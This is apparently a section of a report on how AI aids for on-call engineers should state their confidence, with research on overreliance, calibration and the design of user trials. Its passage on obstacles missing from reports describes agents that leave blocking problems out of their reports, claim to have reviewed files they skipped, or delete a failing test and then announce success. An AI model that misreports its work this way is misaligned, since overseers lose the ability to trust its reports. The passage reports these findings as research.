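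The **Best support** line gives an observation instead of an argument because people accepted far fewer wrong answers when shown retrieved passages than when shown an explanation. The message includes the graph because participants in Warren and colleagues' study readily opened evidence in the same window. Neither experiment involved an outage.

The closest evidence for the "worst fit" line comes from Kim and colleagues' study, in which contradictory explanations led people to follow fewer wrong answers, and from the small experiment with arguments for and against an exam answer. One contrary fact might have the same effect on engineers, but this is an inference. Like two-sided arguments, it could also make them reject right verdicts.

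**Quick test.** The maze experiments suggest that people catch more errors when checking is much easier than the task. Suppose opening the storage graph takes 30 seconds and exposes 80% of wrong verdicts, and catching a wrong verdict saves an hour. Opening the graph then saves time on average whenever the verdict has less than about a 99% chance of being right. Naming the possible results in advance might also help engineers notice what the graph shows, because they would know what to look for. None of the experiments described here tested naming the results in advance or using the four lines together.

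A good test is one whose result depends on which cause is right. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that the deployment is at fault and a 40% chance that storage is. A full pool is almost certain in either case, so seeing one leaves those chances unchanged. Suppose the storage graph would look slow in 90% of cases where storage is at fault but only 5% of cases where the deployment is. If the graph looks slow, the chance that storage is at fault becomes:

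*(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 92%*

If the graph looks normal, that chance falls to about 7%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a slightly slower check can be far more useful than a graph that opens instantly.

The test distinguishes only between the two causes it names. If a third cause, such as a surge in traffic, had filled the pool, storage might look normal and the engineer would become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Wording such as "Normal makes storage less likely" would be safer, though it gives less direction.

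An aid that can read the storage graph should do so before it posts anything. At 02:40 it would then have found the slow node and probably named the right cause. The fourth line is most useful for checks the aid can't make itself, for example when the storage system belongs to another team and only the engineer has access.

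## Saying how sure the aid is

The four-line message for the 02:40 alarm opens with "Likely cause". An engineer could take "likely" to mean 55% or 95%. Under the earlier assumption that following a wrong verdict loses 60 minutes and rejecting a right one loses 20, following the verdict saves time only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A statement of confidence could show the engineer whether the verdict meets that threshold, provided that the statement is accurate and the engineer acts on it.

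### Four ways to express doubt

An aid can express doubt about its record, this verdict, one part of the verdict, or the work behind it:

| What the doubt concerns | Message at 02:40 |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | This aid has named the right cause in 90% of past incidents. |
| Confidence in this case | 60% confident that the 02:25 deployment is the cause. |
| One part of the answer | The connection pool is full. It is less certain that the deployment filled it. |
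| What the aid did not check | Storage response times not checked. |

Overall reliability is the same figure for every alarm, so it may affect how much engineers use the aid but gives them no reason to doubt one verdict more than another. A standing warning has the same weakness. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on wrong answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, because they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. An engineer at 02:40 would probably get more help from "This aid often blames deployments for storage faults" than from a 90% success rate.

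Stating doubt about one part of an answer directs the reader's attention to that part. In some versions of the vehicle-assignment task, the display showed a specific unknown, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, this information could help people accept correct recommendations more often when they also saw how the aid had reached them.

Unlike the other three, the line about storage requires no estimate of probability, because it states only whether the aid queried the storage system.

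### Measuring calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the verdicts turn out to be right. Of all the verdicts that an aid gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. To test this, an evaluator sorts past verdicts into bands by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE), the measure that Zhang and colleagues define in PACE-LM, averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts:

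*ECE = sum over all bands of (verdicts in band ÷ all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|*

Suppose an aid has diagnosed 100 incidents:

| Band | Verdicts | Average confidence | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 95% | 46 | 92% | 3 points |
| Medium | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| Low | 20 | 60% | 8 | 40% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.5 percentage points. The aid is overconfident in every band, most of all in the one where it is least reliable.

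A hundred incidents is a small sample for this check. With eight right verdicts out of 20, the true rate in the low band could plausibly be from about 20% to 64%. The result also depends on where the evaluator draws the bands, because overconfidence in some verdicts can cancel out underconfidence in others within a wide band.

### A calibrated number that helps nobody choose

Suppose a second aid is also right in 75 of the 100 incidents but attaches "75% confident" to every verdict. Its calibration error is zero, but the confidence figure doesn't help the engineer decide which verdicts to follow, because it is the same whether the cause is obvious or obscure.

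Using the times given above, engineers with this aid lose 1,500 minutes over the hundred incidents whether they follow every verdict (25 × 60) or reject every one (75 × 20). With the overconfident aid, they can follow the verdicts in the high band and do their own searches in the other two. They then lose 820 minutes, 240 to wrong verdicts and 580 to needless searches. Even if they trust the stated figures and so follow the medium band too, they lose only 940.

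A low calibration error is therefore a poor reason to choose an aid. Overconfidence is also easier to fix than confidence that never varies. If a team knows that its aid's medium-confidence diagnoses are right 70% of the time, it can label them "70%" instead of "80%". But if the aid gives every diagnosis the same confidence, changing the number won't help engineers tell which diagnoses are more likely to be right.

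The same applies to real aids. PACE-LM's best predictor was 43.4% accurate, so it could have printed "43% confident" under every verdict and been almost perfectly calibrated.

### Pilots who saw confidence change

The best evidence that confidence displays can help comes from a later flight-simulator experiment on icing than the one that compared status and command displays. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had two groups of 15 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence.

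Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. An engineer needs to make the same kind of reversal when the errors return ten minutes after a rollback. An aid that updated its message at that point ("Errors have returned. The deployment now looks less likely") might help the engineer stop treating the failure as a new problem.

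Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. This worked well in the experiment because, as Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Few diagnostic aids would post a diagnosis with an estimated 75% chance of being wrong.

### Students with less extreme labels

Tatasciore and colleagues tested labels that were closer together in 2024. Their 131 students each completed 200 missions in the vehicle task, half with high transparency and half with low. For 67 of the students, the aid also marked each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which the training defined as 90% and 60%. The aid used both labels equally often and was right 75% of the time overall.

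The labels brought no overall benefit in accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students clearly used them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they accepted fewer right recommendations, rejected more wrong ones, took longer and found the work harder. Their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones within each type of mission did not differ, so the label changed only how readily they accepted recommendations. High transparency gave students more to inspect when the aid was unsure, but this didn't help either.

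Some arithmetic may explain why the net effect was so small. In 100 missions, the aid would give 45 right and five wrong recommendations labeled highly confident, and 30 right and 20 wrong labeled somewhat confident. Suppose the labels made students five percentage points more likely to accept the highly confident recommendations and five points less likely to accept the others. They would then accept 0.75 more right recommendations and 0.75 fewer wrong ones, an improvement of 1.5 decisions per hundred, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

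The labels also gave students little reason to act very differently. Students chose between two vehicles, so a recommendation that is right 60% of the time still beats guessing, and a student without a better judgement should accept it. An engineer should act differently at 90% than at 60%, because the two fall on opposite sides of the 75% line. The same label can therefore be more useful in an outage, especially if the engineer can quickly check the doubtful cases.

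Time pressure may also make confidence labels more useful. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which people performed better with three-level alarms ("ok", "potentially too high" and "too high") than with two-level ones. They also had a second task, and may have depended more on the alarm because they had less time to check it. An on-call engineer with several alarms similarly has other work and little time to check each one.

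### "I'm not sure, but"

Language models can express doubt in ordinary sentences, and researchers have tested whether people take notice. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people looked up medical information with an AI search engine whose answers expressed uncertainty either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) summarises this line of research as showing that hedged wording reduces overreliance, but how well it works depends on the exact words.

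*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) shows how much an answer's wording affects whether people rely on it. People saw trivia answers that opened with different phrases, and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up.

| Opening of the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
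| It's most likely | 84% |
| I'm quite sure it's | 92% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Every published percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. The 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is harder to dismiss, although few writers would choose carefully between them. "Most likely" produced nearly as much reliance as "certain", so the "Likely cause" at the top of the 02:40 message may do little to warn anyone.

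The strongest hedges lead to too little reliance instead. Chat models most often expressed doubt with "I'm not sure", and almost nobody relied on an answer that began with that phrase. If engineers reacted similarly, they would reject nearly every diagnosis that opened this way, including correct ones. They might reject fewer, though, because diagnosing an outage themselves takes far more effort than looking up a trivia answer.

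### Disclaimers, highlighting and answers left unstated

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. Its 400 participants worked on logic questions or on numerical estimates, such as how many chickpeas were in a picture. The control group received a recommended answer with an explanation. For the others, the researchers either added a disclaimer about the limits of language models, highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was high, or removed the final answer but kept the steps needed to work it out.

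These changes reduced overreliance in some conditions but did not generally improve appropriate reliance. That could happen if people simply became less willing to accept any advice, right or wrong. The researchers also doubted that a fixed disclaimer would keep its effect over long use, and an engineer who has read the same one under 200 alarms probably no longer notices it.

Highlighting worked much better in a study by Spatharioti and colleagues. They asked 120 online participants to choose between pairs of cars by comparing the ratio of cargo space to length, using a search tool that ran on GPT-3. On the last of three comparisons, the tool tended to give a wrong measurement. One group saw plain text, another saw measurements marked in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third saw the red marks plus green marks on the remaining measurements.

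On the last comparison, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with red marks and 58% of those with both colours. Accuracy on the easier comparisons stayed high in all three groups, so the marks seem to have helped people tell good answers from bad ones instead of making them doubt every answer. People rated the tool about equally reliable with and without the marks.

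The highlighting worked by prompting people to check. Among those who began by asking the tool to compare both cars at once, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question on the last comparison, compared with five of 24 on the one before. Without highlighting, only two of 19 did so on either comparison.

The test conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers had given the tool correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last comparison. Red therefore marked real errors more reliably than it normally would, and asking again usually gave the right answer. An engineer who asks the aid the same question again at 02:40 may well get the same wrong diagnosis.

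The doubtful part of a diagnosis is also harder to mark than a doubtful number. Every noun and figure in "The 02:25 deployment has exhausted the database connection pool" is accurate, but the causal link between them is wrong. A model's probability for a word measures how predictable the word was, which is a poor guide to whether one event caused another. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an experiment with programmers in which highlighting code people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code to which the model assigned a low probability. The equivalent for an outage diagnosis would be to mark the kinds of claims engineers have most often corrected.

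### Where the number could come from

An aid needs some way of arriving at its confidence. Zhang and colleagues designed PACE-LM for cloud incidents, where the predictor that names the cause may change from one service to the next and may reveal nothing except its text. A separate language model therefore estimates the confidence, in three steps:

1. It receives the current incident along with similar past incidents and their known causes, and rates how strong a basis they provide for judging this one.
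2. It rates the proposed cause against the same past incidents.
3. An optimisation step combines the two ratings into one confidence figure.

A verdict can sound plausible simply because nobody has seen anything similar, so it is useful to rate its basis separately. For an alarm with no close precedent, the rating of the basis should be low, however sensible the proposed cause looks. Zhang and colleagues report that the method produces calibrated estimates and works with different root-cause predictors.

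The method could still fail at 02:40. If the company's records contain fifty incidents in which a deployment filled the connection pool, they would seem to be a strong basis for judging this one, because the deployment would fit them well. The aid would then give a wrong verdict with confidence. Past incidents can show that an alarm is unfamiliar, but they are less useful when an unfamiliar fault resembles a common one.

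Asking the model for its own confidence is simpler. Spatharioti and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models can learn to attach confidence levels to their answers, though those levels are not always calibrated, particularly in complex settings. That research predates the models of 2026, so it is weak evidence of whether a current model's "80%" can be trusted.

Calibration depends on the model, the task and the mix of cases, so even a recent published figure may not apply to an operations team's incidents. An aid that is well calibrated on general-knowledge questions could be badly overconfident about one company's storage faults, and its calibration could change with the next model version. The team has to compare the aid's stated confidence with confirmed causes in its own incidents, and start a new record when the model changes.

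Phrases that express confidence need the same treatment as numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used a model to write 50 versions of the same answer, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to refusing to reply, and people then annotated the wording. A team could ask its engineers what probability they attach to "likely" or "fairly sure", and let the aid use only the phrases they agree on.

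### When to give no verdict

Sometimes the aid's best guess is too uncertain to be worth posting. In the process-control experiment by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, people did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. Whether posting an uncertain diagnosis does more harm than good on average depends partly on how readily engineers follow wrong ones.

As before, p is the chance that the verdict is right and L the minutes lost by following a wrong one. Let g be the minutes that a right verdict saves compared with searching alone, and f the overreliance rate. If engineers follow every right verdict, posting it saves time on average when:

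*p × g > (1 − p) × f × L*

With g = 20 and L = 60, the thresholds are:

| Wrong verdicts followed | Post the verdict if its chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| All | 75% |
| Half | 60% |
| A quarter | 43% |

A team whose engineers check carefully can therefore let the aid post weaker guesses. In the earlier example, verdicts in the low band were right 40% of the time. Posting them would save time only if engineers followed less than about 22% of the wrong verdicts.

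Marking a verdict as doubtful may lower f enough to make the verdict worth posting. But the mark will also make engineers reject some correct verdicts, as happened with the pilots and the students, and the formula doesn't count that loss. When the aid can't distinguish between two causes, it could name both and add the quick test. This keeps most of the useful information without giving the engineer a single cause to accept.

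An aid that gives no diagnosis should still post a message. If nothing appears on the ticket, the engineer can't tell whether the aid is still working, has crashed or has found no cause. A message such as "No likely cause found. Deployments and traffic checked. Storage not checked" takes five seconds to read and gives the engineer a place to start. Blanchard and colleagues list explicit statements that no source data exist as one of the cues that have changed people's behaviour, though they doubt that organisations' AI advisors would provide such statements unprompted.

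### Obstacles missing from the report

A confidence figure can mislead when the aid doesn't report what it failed to check. Suppose that at 02:36 the aid tried to read the storage graphs, lacked permission, and continued without them. Its diagnosis would look the same as if it had read the graphs and found storage normal.

Current models do make omissions of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the system card calls these "known obstacles", which means the models had run into the problems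 and failed to report them.

Models from more than one company have this habit. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each agent's final report with a record of what it had opened. In two-thirds of runs, the agent skipped some of the files. In about four-fifths of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with such claims as in runs where they opened every file.

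If agents that opened every file never reported a gap, then by these figures about 60% of the reports that mentioned no gap came from incomplete reviews. An engineer who reads a diagnosis with no stated gaps shouldn't assume that the review was complete.

Serious cases appear to be much rarer in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to grade thousands of real coding sessions and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of those from Transluce, the organisation behind the study. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set of tests. But the study counted behaviour as severe only if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, so an unmentioned gap in a diagnosis might not count, even if it kept an engineer from checking storage.

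None of this research concerned outages, and an agent has more chances to skip work when reading a large collection of files than when querying a few graphs. Still, the remedy takes little effort. Instructions to the model help, and software can also fill in the "not checked" line from the query log, as in the earlier list of causes, if the log includes failed queries. The line should cover only the few checks that bear on the verdict, because engineers would soon give a list of forty unexamined items as little attention as a disclaimer.

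### Numbers, words or colours

No format for stating an aid's certainty has a clear advantage for someone with seconds to read it. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two studies by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange dots, helped by an aid that gave its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage. None of these formats improved how people used the aid. Other research they cite found that people judged about equally well from words and from numbers.

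Both formats have drawbacks. A number such as 63% looks precise even if it comes from a handful of incidents, and a half-asleep engineer has to compare it with some threshold. Words are quicker to take in, but readers may not know where one category ends and the next begins, which is why Tatasciore and colleagues taught their students what the two labels meant.

Engineers notice colour fastest, but it can convey very little. In pilot tests, Spatharioti and colleagues found that schemes with more than two colours worked less well than those with one or two. Adding green to the red marks raised accuracy from 53% to 58%, a difference of about two people in groups of about 40, so there is little reason to include it. Engineers might also take a green mark as permission to skip the check. Many incident pages already use red for the severity of the outage, which an engineer could confuse with doubt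 about its cause.

A reasonable compromise is a plain word followed by the count behind it. The engineer can act on the word alone, and the count gives it a fixed meaning and shows how much experience supports it. For the 02:40 alarm, "Likely cause" would become "Possible cause", and the message would gain one line:

"Unsure: 12 of the last 20 verdicts at this level were right. Storage not checked (no access)."

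Twelve out of 20 is 60%, below the 75% at which an immediate rollback is worthwhile. The line also shows which missing information matters most here, and an engineer with access to the storage graph can find it in about thirty seconds.

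## Testing a format with engineers before and after release

No experiment has tested the message for the 02:40 alarm on engineers during an outage, so a company that wants to use it has to run its own trial.

Testing an aid's accuracy and asking engineers whether it is useful isn't enough to show whether they would notice a wrong summary. The *ARGUS* team used these two methods when it introduced ten known faults into a test system, scored the aid's summaries for correctness, and interviewed six engineers about its usefulness. An accurate aid also may not make its users more accurate. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own.

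Researchers at Ohio State University test people and software together in what they call Joint Activity Testing. They developed the method in 2020 to fill a gap in how AI is introduced into risky work such as medicine and defence, according to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*. TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) describes a trial in which more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used three AI tools on ten historical patient cases. A company can run a similar test by having its engineers use an AI tool to diagnose past outages.

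### Choosing incidents and writing wrong verdicts

The evaluator starts with past incidents whose causes are certain, ideally because a repair aimed at that cause worked and the fault never came back. Faults introduced on purpose, as in the ARGUS tests, have even more certain causes but are probably tidier than real ones. Engineers who handled an incident or read its review shouldn't get it in the trial. The aid shouldn't see the review either. If it can search the company's records, the evaluator has to hide everything written after the alarm, because the aid may copy the answer from the review.

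Each test incident needs a correct diagnosis and a plausible wrong one. The aid's own mistakes are the best source of wrong diagnoses, because invented ones may be too obvious. *Causely* (2026), a software vendor's paper, contains a good example. When researchers asked Codex for the cause of an incident that did not exist, it found connection errors in the checkout logs and attributed them to a restart in the product catalogue 74 minutes earlier. The vendor had a commercial reason to show a rival approach failing, but the mistake is the right kind for a trial because the errors and the restart were real and only the causal link between them was false.

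Engineers must also be able to discover that the verdict is wrong. In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) had 18 people mix coloured water on a rig that imitates an industrial machine. A language model gave them instructions through an augmented-reality headset, and three of the 16 steps in the first task were wrong. People could catch the errors by looking carefully at the rig or reading a correct manual displayed beside the instructions.

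For each incident, half of the engineers should see the right verdict and half the wrong one. Otherwise the incidents with wrong verdicts may be harder than the rest. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on questions that follow an AI's plan, the choice of task substantially affected how accurately people judged the AI's work.

### Running the session

Software assigns a format at random for each engineer and incident, and leaves some incidents without a verdict. The formats present the same verdict and differ only in the property under test. One engineer might work through 20 incidents, four without a verdict and eight in each of two formats, with two wrong verdicts per format. The session should open with a run of correct verdicts, since engineers will normally have seen correct ones before they see a wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues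 showed radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions.

The deadline can come from the company's own records, such as the typical time between an alarm and the first attempted repair. If that is eight minutes, the session takes two hours and 40 minutes. The graphs should change as they did during the original incident. Most randomised trials of language models that help doctors with diagnosis used static written cases, but the primary care simulation gave physicians suggestions during a live consultation, while they were still gathering information.

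Engineers also need other work during the test, such as answering a colleague's request for an update every two minutes and acknowledging unrelated alarms. The evaluator should score this work too, because an engineer who catches every wrong verdict by neglecting it may not catch them on a busy night.

Before the trial, the evaluator lists the readings that would confirm or refute each diagnosis. Software then records which of these the engineer opens, how long each stays open, and what the engineer does next. Manzey and colleagues measured checking this way, counting only what students opened between the alarm and their first repair order.

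Eye tracking may add little to such a record. In Rejc's experiment, people who trusted the AI more looked somewhat longer at its chat window and less at the manual. But the time people spent looking at either was not significantly related to how many wrong instructions they followed.

Neither method shows whether people took in what they saw, but the evaluator can test this with a questionnaire like the one that revealed "looking but not seeing" among the 88 students. Right after the final diagnosis, the students answered questions about what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how those readings related to one another. They thought the session would run longer, so they couldn't prepare for the questions. Asking after every incident would probably make people read more carefully in the next one, so it is better to ask only after the last wrong verdict.

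The session ends, as Rejc's did, with a debriefing in which the evaluator reveals the planted errors. An engineer who isn't told about them could return to on-call duty with a false belief about the company's storage. Managers should not see individual scores, since engineers who expect to be graded will check more than they would at 02:40.

### How many engineers a trial needs

Suppose engineers follow 50% of wrong verdicts with the current format, and the company hopes that a new one will lower this to 35%. If each engineer sees one format and one wrong verdict, each group needs:

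*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.84 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, or 167 engineers per group. The spacecraft experiment that compared degrees of automation had 14 students per group, which would give about a 13% chance of detecting this difference. Detecting a larger difference, such as 50% versus 20%, requires only 36 engineers per group.

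Few companies have 334 engineers to spare, so it is tempting to give each one several wrong verdicts. How much this saves depends on how alike one person's decisions are. Let r be their correlation, which is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if a person who follows one wrong verdict follows them all. With m wrong verdicts each, a group needs n × [1 + (m − 1) × r] ÷ m people:

| Wrong verdicts per engineer | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
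|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| 4 | 42 | 67 | 105 |
| 10 | 17 | 47 | 92 |

Rejc's results suggest that r can be high. Seven of the 18 participants followed none of the three wrong instructions, five followed one, two followed two, and four followed all three. If everyone had had the same chance of following each instruction, about one person would have followed all three. These counts imply an r of roughly 0.5, although 18 people are too few for a precise estimate. At that value, going from four wrong verdicts to ten would reduce the number of engineers needed per group by only 13.

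Showing every engineer both formats reduces the number of engineers needed much further, because each person's general readiness to accept verdicts affects both formats equally and cancels out. The total needed is n × (1 − r) ÷ k, where k is the number of wrong verdicts per format. With r = 0.5 and two wrong verdicts per format, 42 engineers are enough. This assumes that seeing one format doesn't change how people use the other, which may be false if engineers learn from one format to open the storage graph.

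With this design, a team of eight could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more. But if seven of the eight follow the same wrong verdict, the team has still found a dangerous message, whatever the average result.

### How people change after catching an error

Repeated wrong diagnoses also change the behaviour that the trial is meant to measure. Among the 88 students, those who had seen the aid fail once rarely followed a later wrong diagnosis. Their trust fell again after that second error, but less than after the first.

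The effect on a trial can be large. Suppose engineers follow 50% of wrong verdicts with one format and 35% with the other until they catch an error, then 10% with either format. Over four wrong verdicts, the averages are 28.8% and 19.5%. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to about nine, and detecting it takes about twice as many decisions, which offsets much of the benefit of testing each engineer repeatedly. The evaluator should therefore analyse each engineer's first wrong verdict separately and, where possible, stop the replay before the engineer learns whether the repair worked.

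People become more careful mainly about the type of failure they have experienced. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), 23 engineering students trained on the spacecraft simulator. The experimenters warned all of them that the aid could fail, but only about half saw it fail in training, when it raised no alarm for two of ten faults. In the test, the aid missed two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

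| | Only warned | Experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Students who had only heard the warning caught up after a single real failure. But experiencing missed alarms did not affect how thoroughly students checked diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost equal numbers from each group. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

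These groups were tiny, but the two experiments fit together well and suggest that training has to include each kind of failure. Even then, training will probably reduce automation bias without preventing it, as one would expect from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

Rejc's participants changed less. Eight of the 18 followed the first wrong instruction and six followed the third. Their trust fell after the first task and did not recover over two more tasks with 34 correct steps. It fell from 2.98 to 2.17 out of 5 among those who had followed no wrong instruction, and from 3.14 to 2.92 among the rest. The difference between these drops was not statistically significant, but it makes sense that people who noticed the errors would lose more trust.

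People may learn nothing from repeated errors if they don't notice them. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw 12 wrong suggestions, and the least experienced still rated only 19.8% of those images correctly, compared with 79.7% when the suggestion was right. The most experienced rated 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 82.3% when it was right.

### Results that mislead

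Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to collect, but it is the least useful for choosing a format because people often prefer formats that don't help them find errors. A link between trust and errors is also hard to interpret. In Rejc's experiment, people who trusted the AI more after the first task had followed more of its wrong instructions, but lower trust may partly be a result of having caught the AI's errors.

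A trial with too many wrong verdicts favours formats that make people sceptical. Suppose a warning makes engineers reject an extra ten in every 100 verdicts, right and wrong alike. If half of the trial's verdicts are wrong, the gains and losses cancel out. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, nine of those ten extra rejections would be mistakes. The evaluator can correct for this by measuring overreliance and underreliance separately and weighting them by the aid's real accuracy, but that doesn't undo any extra caution engineers learned during the session. Keeping four wrong verdicts at a realistic error rate of 10% would require 40 incidents with the aid, or more than five hours at eight minutes each.

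Measuring the harm from wrong verdicts requires a condition in which people work without the aid. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers. Compared with working alone, this raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The paper calls this difference overreliance. But even when the model was wrong, people who saw the two answers did no worse than people working alone, so the difference shows a missing benefit more clearly than a harm. The mammogram figures have no such baseline. They compare right suggestions with wrong ones, and the images with wrong suggestions could also have been harder to read.

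Incidents that are too easy make every format look safe. If engineers can find the cause from the alarm alone, they will reject a wrong verdict however the aid words it. A few colleagues who won't take part in the trial should first try the incidents without the aid. The useful incidents are those that only some of these colleagues solve before the deadline.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* points out that an average gain can mask rare but severe failures. This can happen even in a well-designed trial. A format that saves two minutes in 19 incidents but leads every engineer to delete a healthy database in the twentieth should not pass. Reporting the results of each incident, including the most harmful action anyone took, would reveal such a failure.

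### Monitoring after release

Once engineers use the aid on real incidents, many teams would probably look first at how often they override it. This figure is ambiguous. Two teams could each reject 14 of 100 verdicts from an aid that is right 90 times:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts rejected | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 10 | 0 |
| All overrides | 14 | 14 |

Team A caught every error and Team B caught none, but this difference is hard to interpret. A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the aid may have improved or the engineers may have stopped checking.

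Time to repair varies too much to be a reliable test of a format. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) followed a team of eight on-call engineers at Amazon who used an AI aid for 17 weeks and 232 incidents. In the first eight weeks, the weekly average time to resolve an alarm ticket ranged from less than a day to almost 13 days. It fell after the third week, but the study had no comparison group and the aid's tools kept changing. D'Antonio and Xie later wished they had measured time to diagnosis instead. The engineers praised the aid and wanted to keep it, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether they caught its mistakes.

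Comparing accepted verdicts with later incident reviews is more informative. The Amazon system does a simple version of this. When a ticket closes, a second AI agent compares the aid's first assessment with the recorded resolution and suggests changes to the runbook, the team's written procedures. A similar agent could flag verdicts that turned out to be wrong.

Comparing verdicts with ticket resolutions would miss some of the most important errors. If an engineer rolls back the 02:25 deployment and the storage node recovers by itself, the ticket will list the rollback as the fix, and the resolution will match the verdict even though both are wrong. So for a random sample of accepted verdicts, someone who hasn't seen the verdict should diagnose the incident from the original data. Even if this turns up no errors in 60 verdicts, the true error rate could still be up to about 5%. Reviewers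 should also audit every incident that returns within a few days of being closed.

InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has identified human monitoring as hard to scale when organisations deploy AI quickly. Logs of what engineers open can help the people monitoring them decide where to spend their limited time. In Bahner and colleagues' study, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 89% for those who caught it. A team that rarely opens the evidence is probably at risk of following wrong diagnoses. Opening it doesn't rule out that risk, because many of the students in Manzey and colleagues' study opened everything they needed and still missed the error.

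Incident drills can expose engineers to wrong verdicts, which are rare in real use. With a very accurate aid, each engineer may see only about one a year, or eight across a team of eight. A quarterly drill with one wrong verdict per engineer would add 32 a year. The drills must use a test system, because planting a wrong verdict in a live outage could prolong it. Drills also give engineers practice at catching errors, so those engineers may do better than a newcomer facing a first wrong verdict.

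Engineers should do some drills without the AI aid. InfoQ describes a concern among incident specialists that AI will handle routine faults, leaving engineers with harder incidents and less practice. The specialists recommend simulations, tabletop exercises and "game days", in which teams rehearse their response to a failure.

### Retesting when the model changes

A new model can be wrong about different incidents than the old one, or its mistakes can be more convincing. Before switching, the team should run the new model on the saved incidents, again hiding later records, and compare its wrong verdicts with the old model's. Engineers only need to spend time reading the differences.

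A more accurate model still needs a trial with people, because its remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, but engineers follow 80% of its wrong verdicts, up from 50% with the old model. The model would make half as many errors, but the engineers' commission errors would fall by only a fifth, from five per 100 incidents to four.

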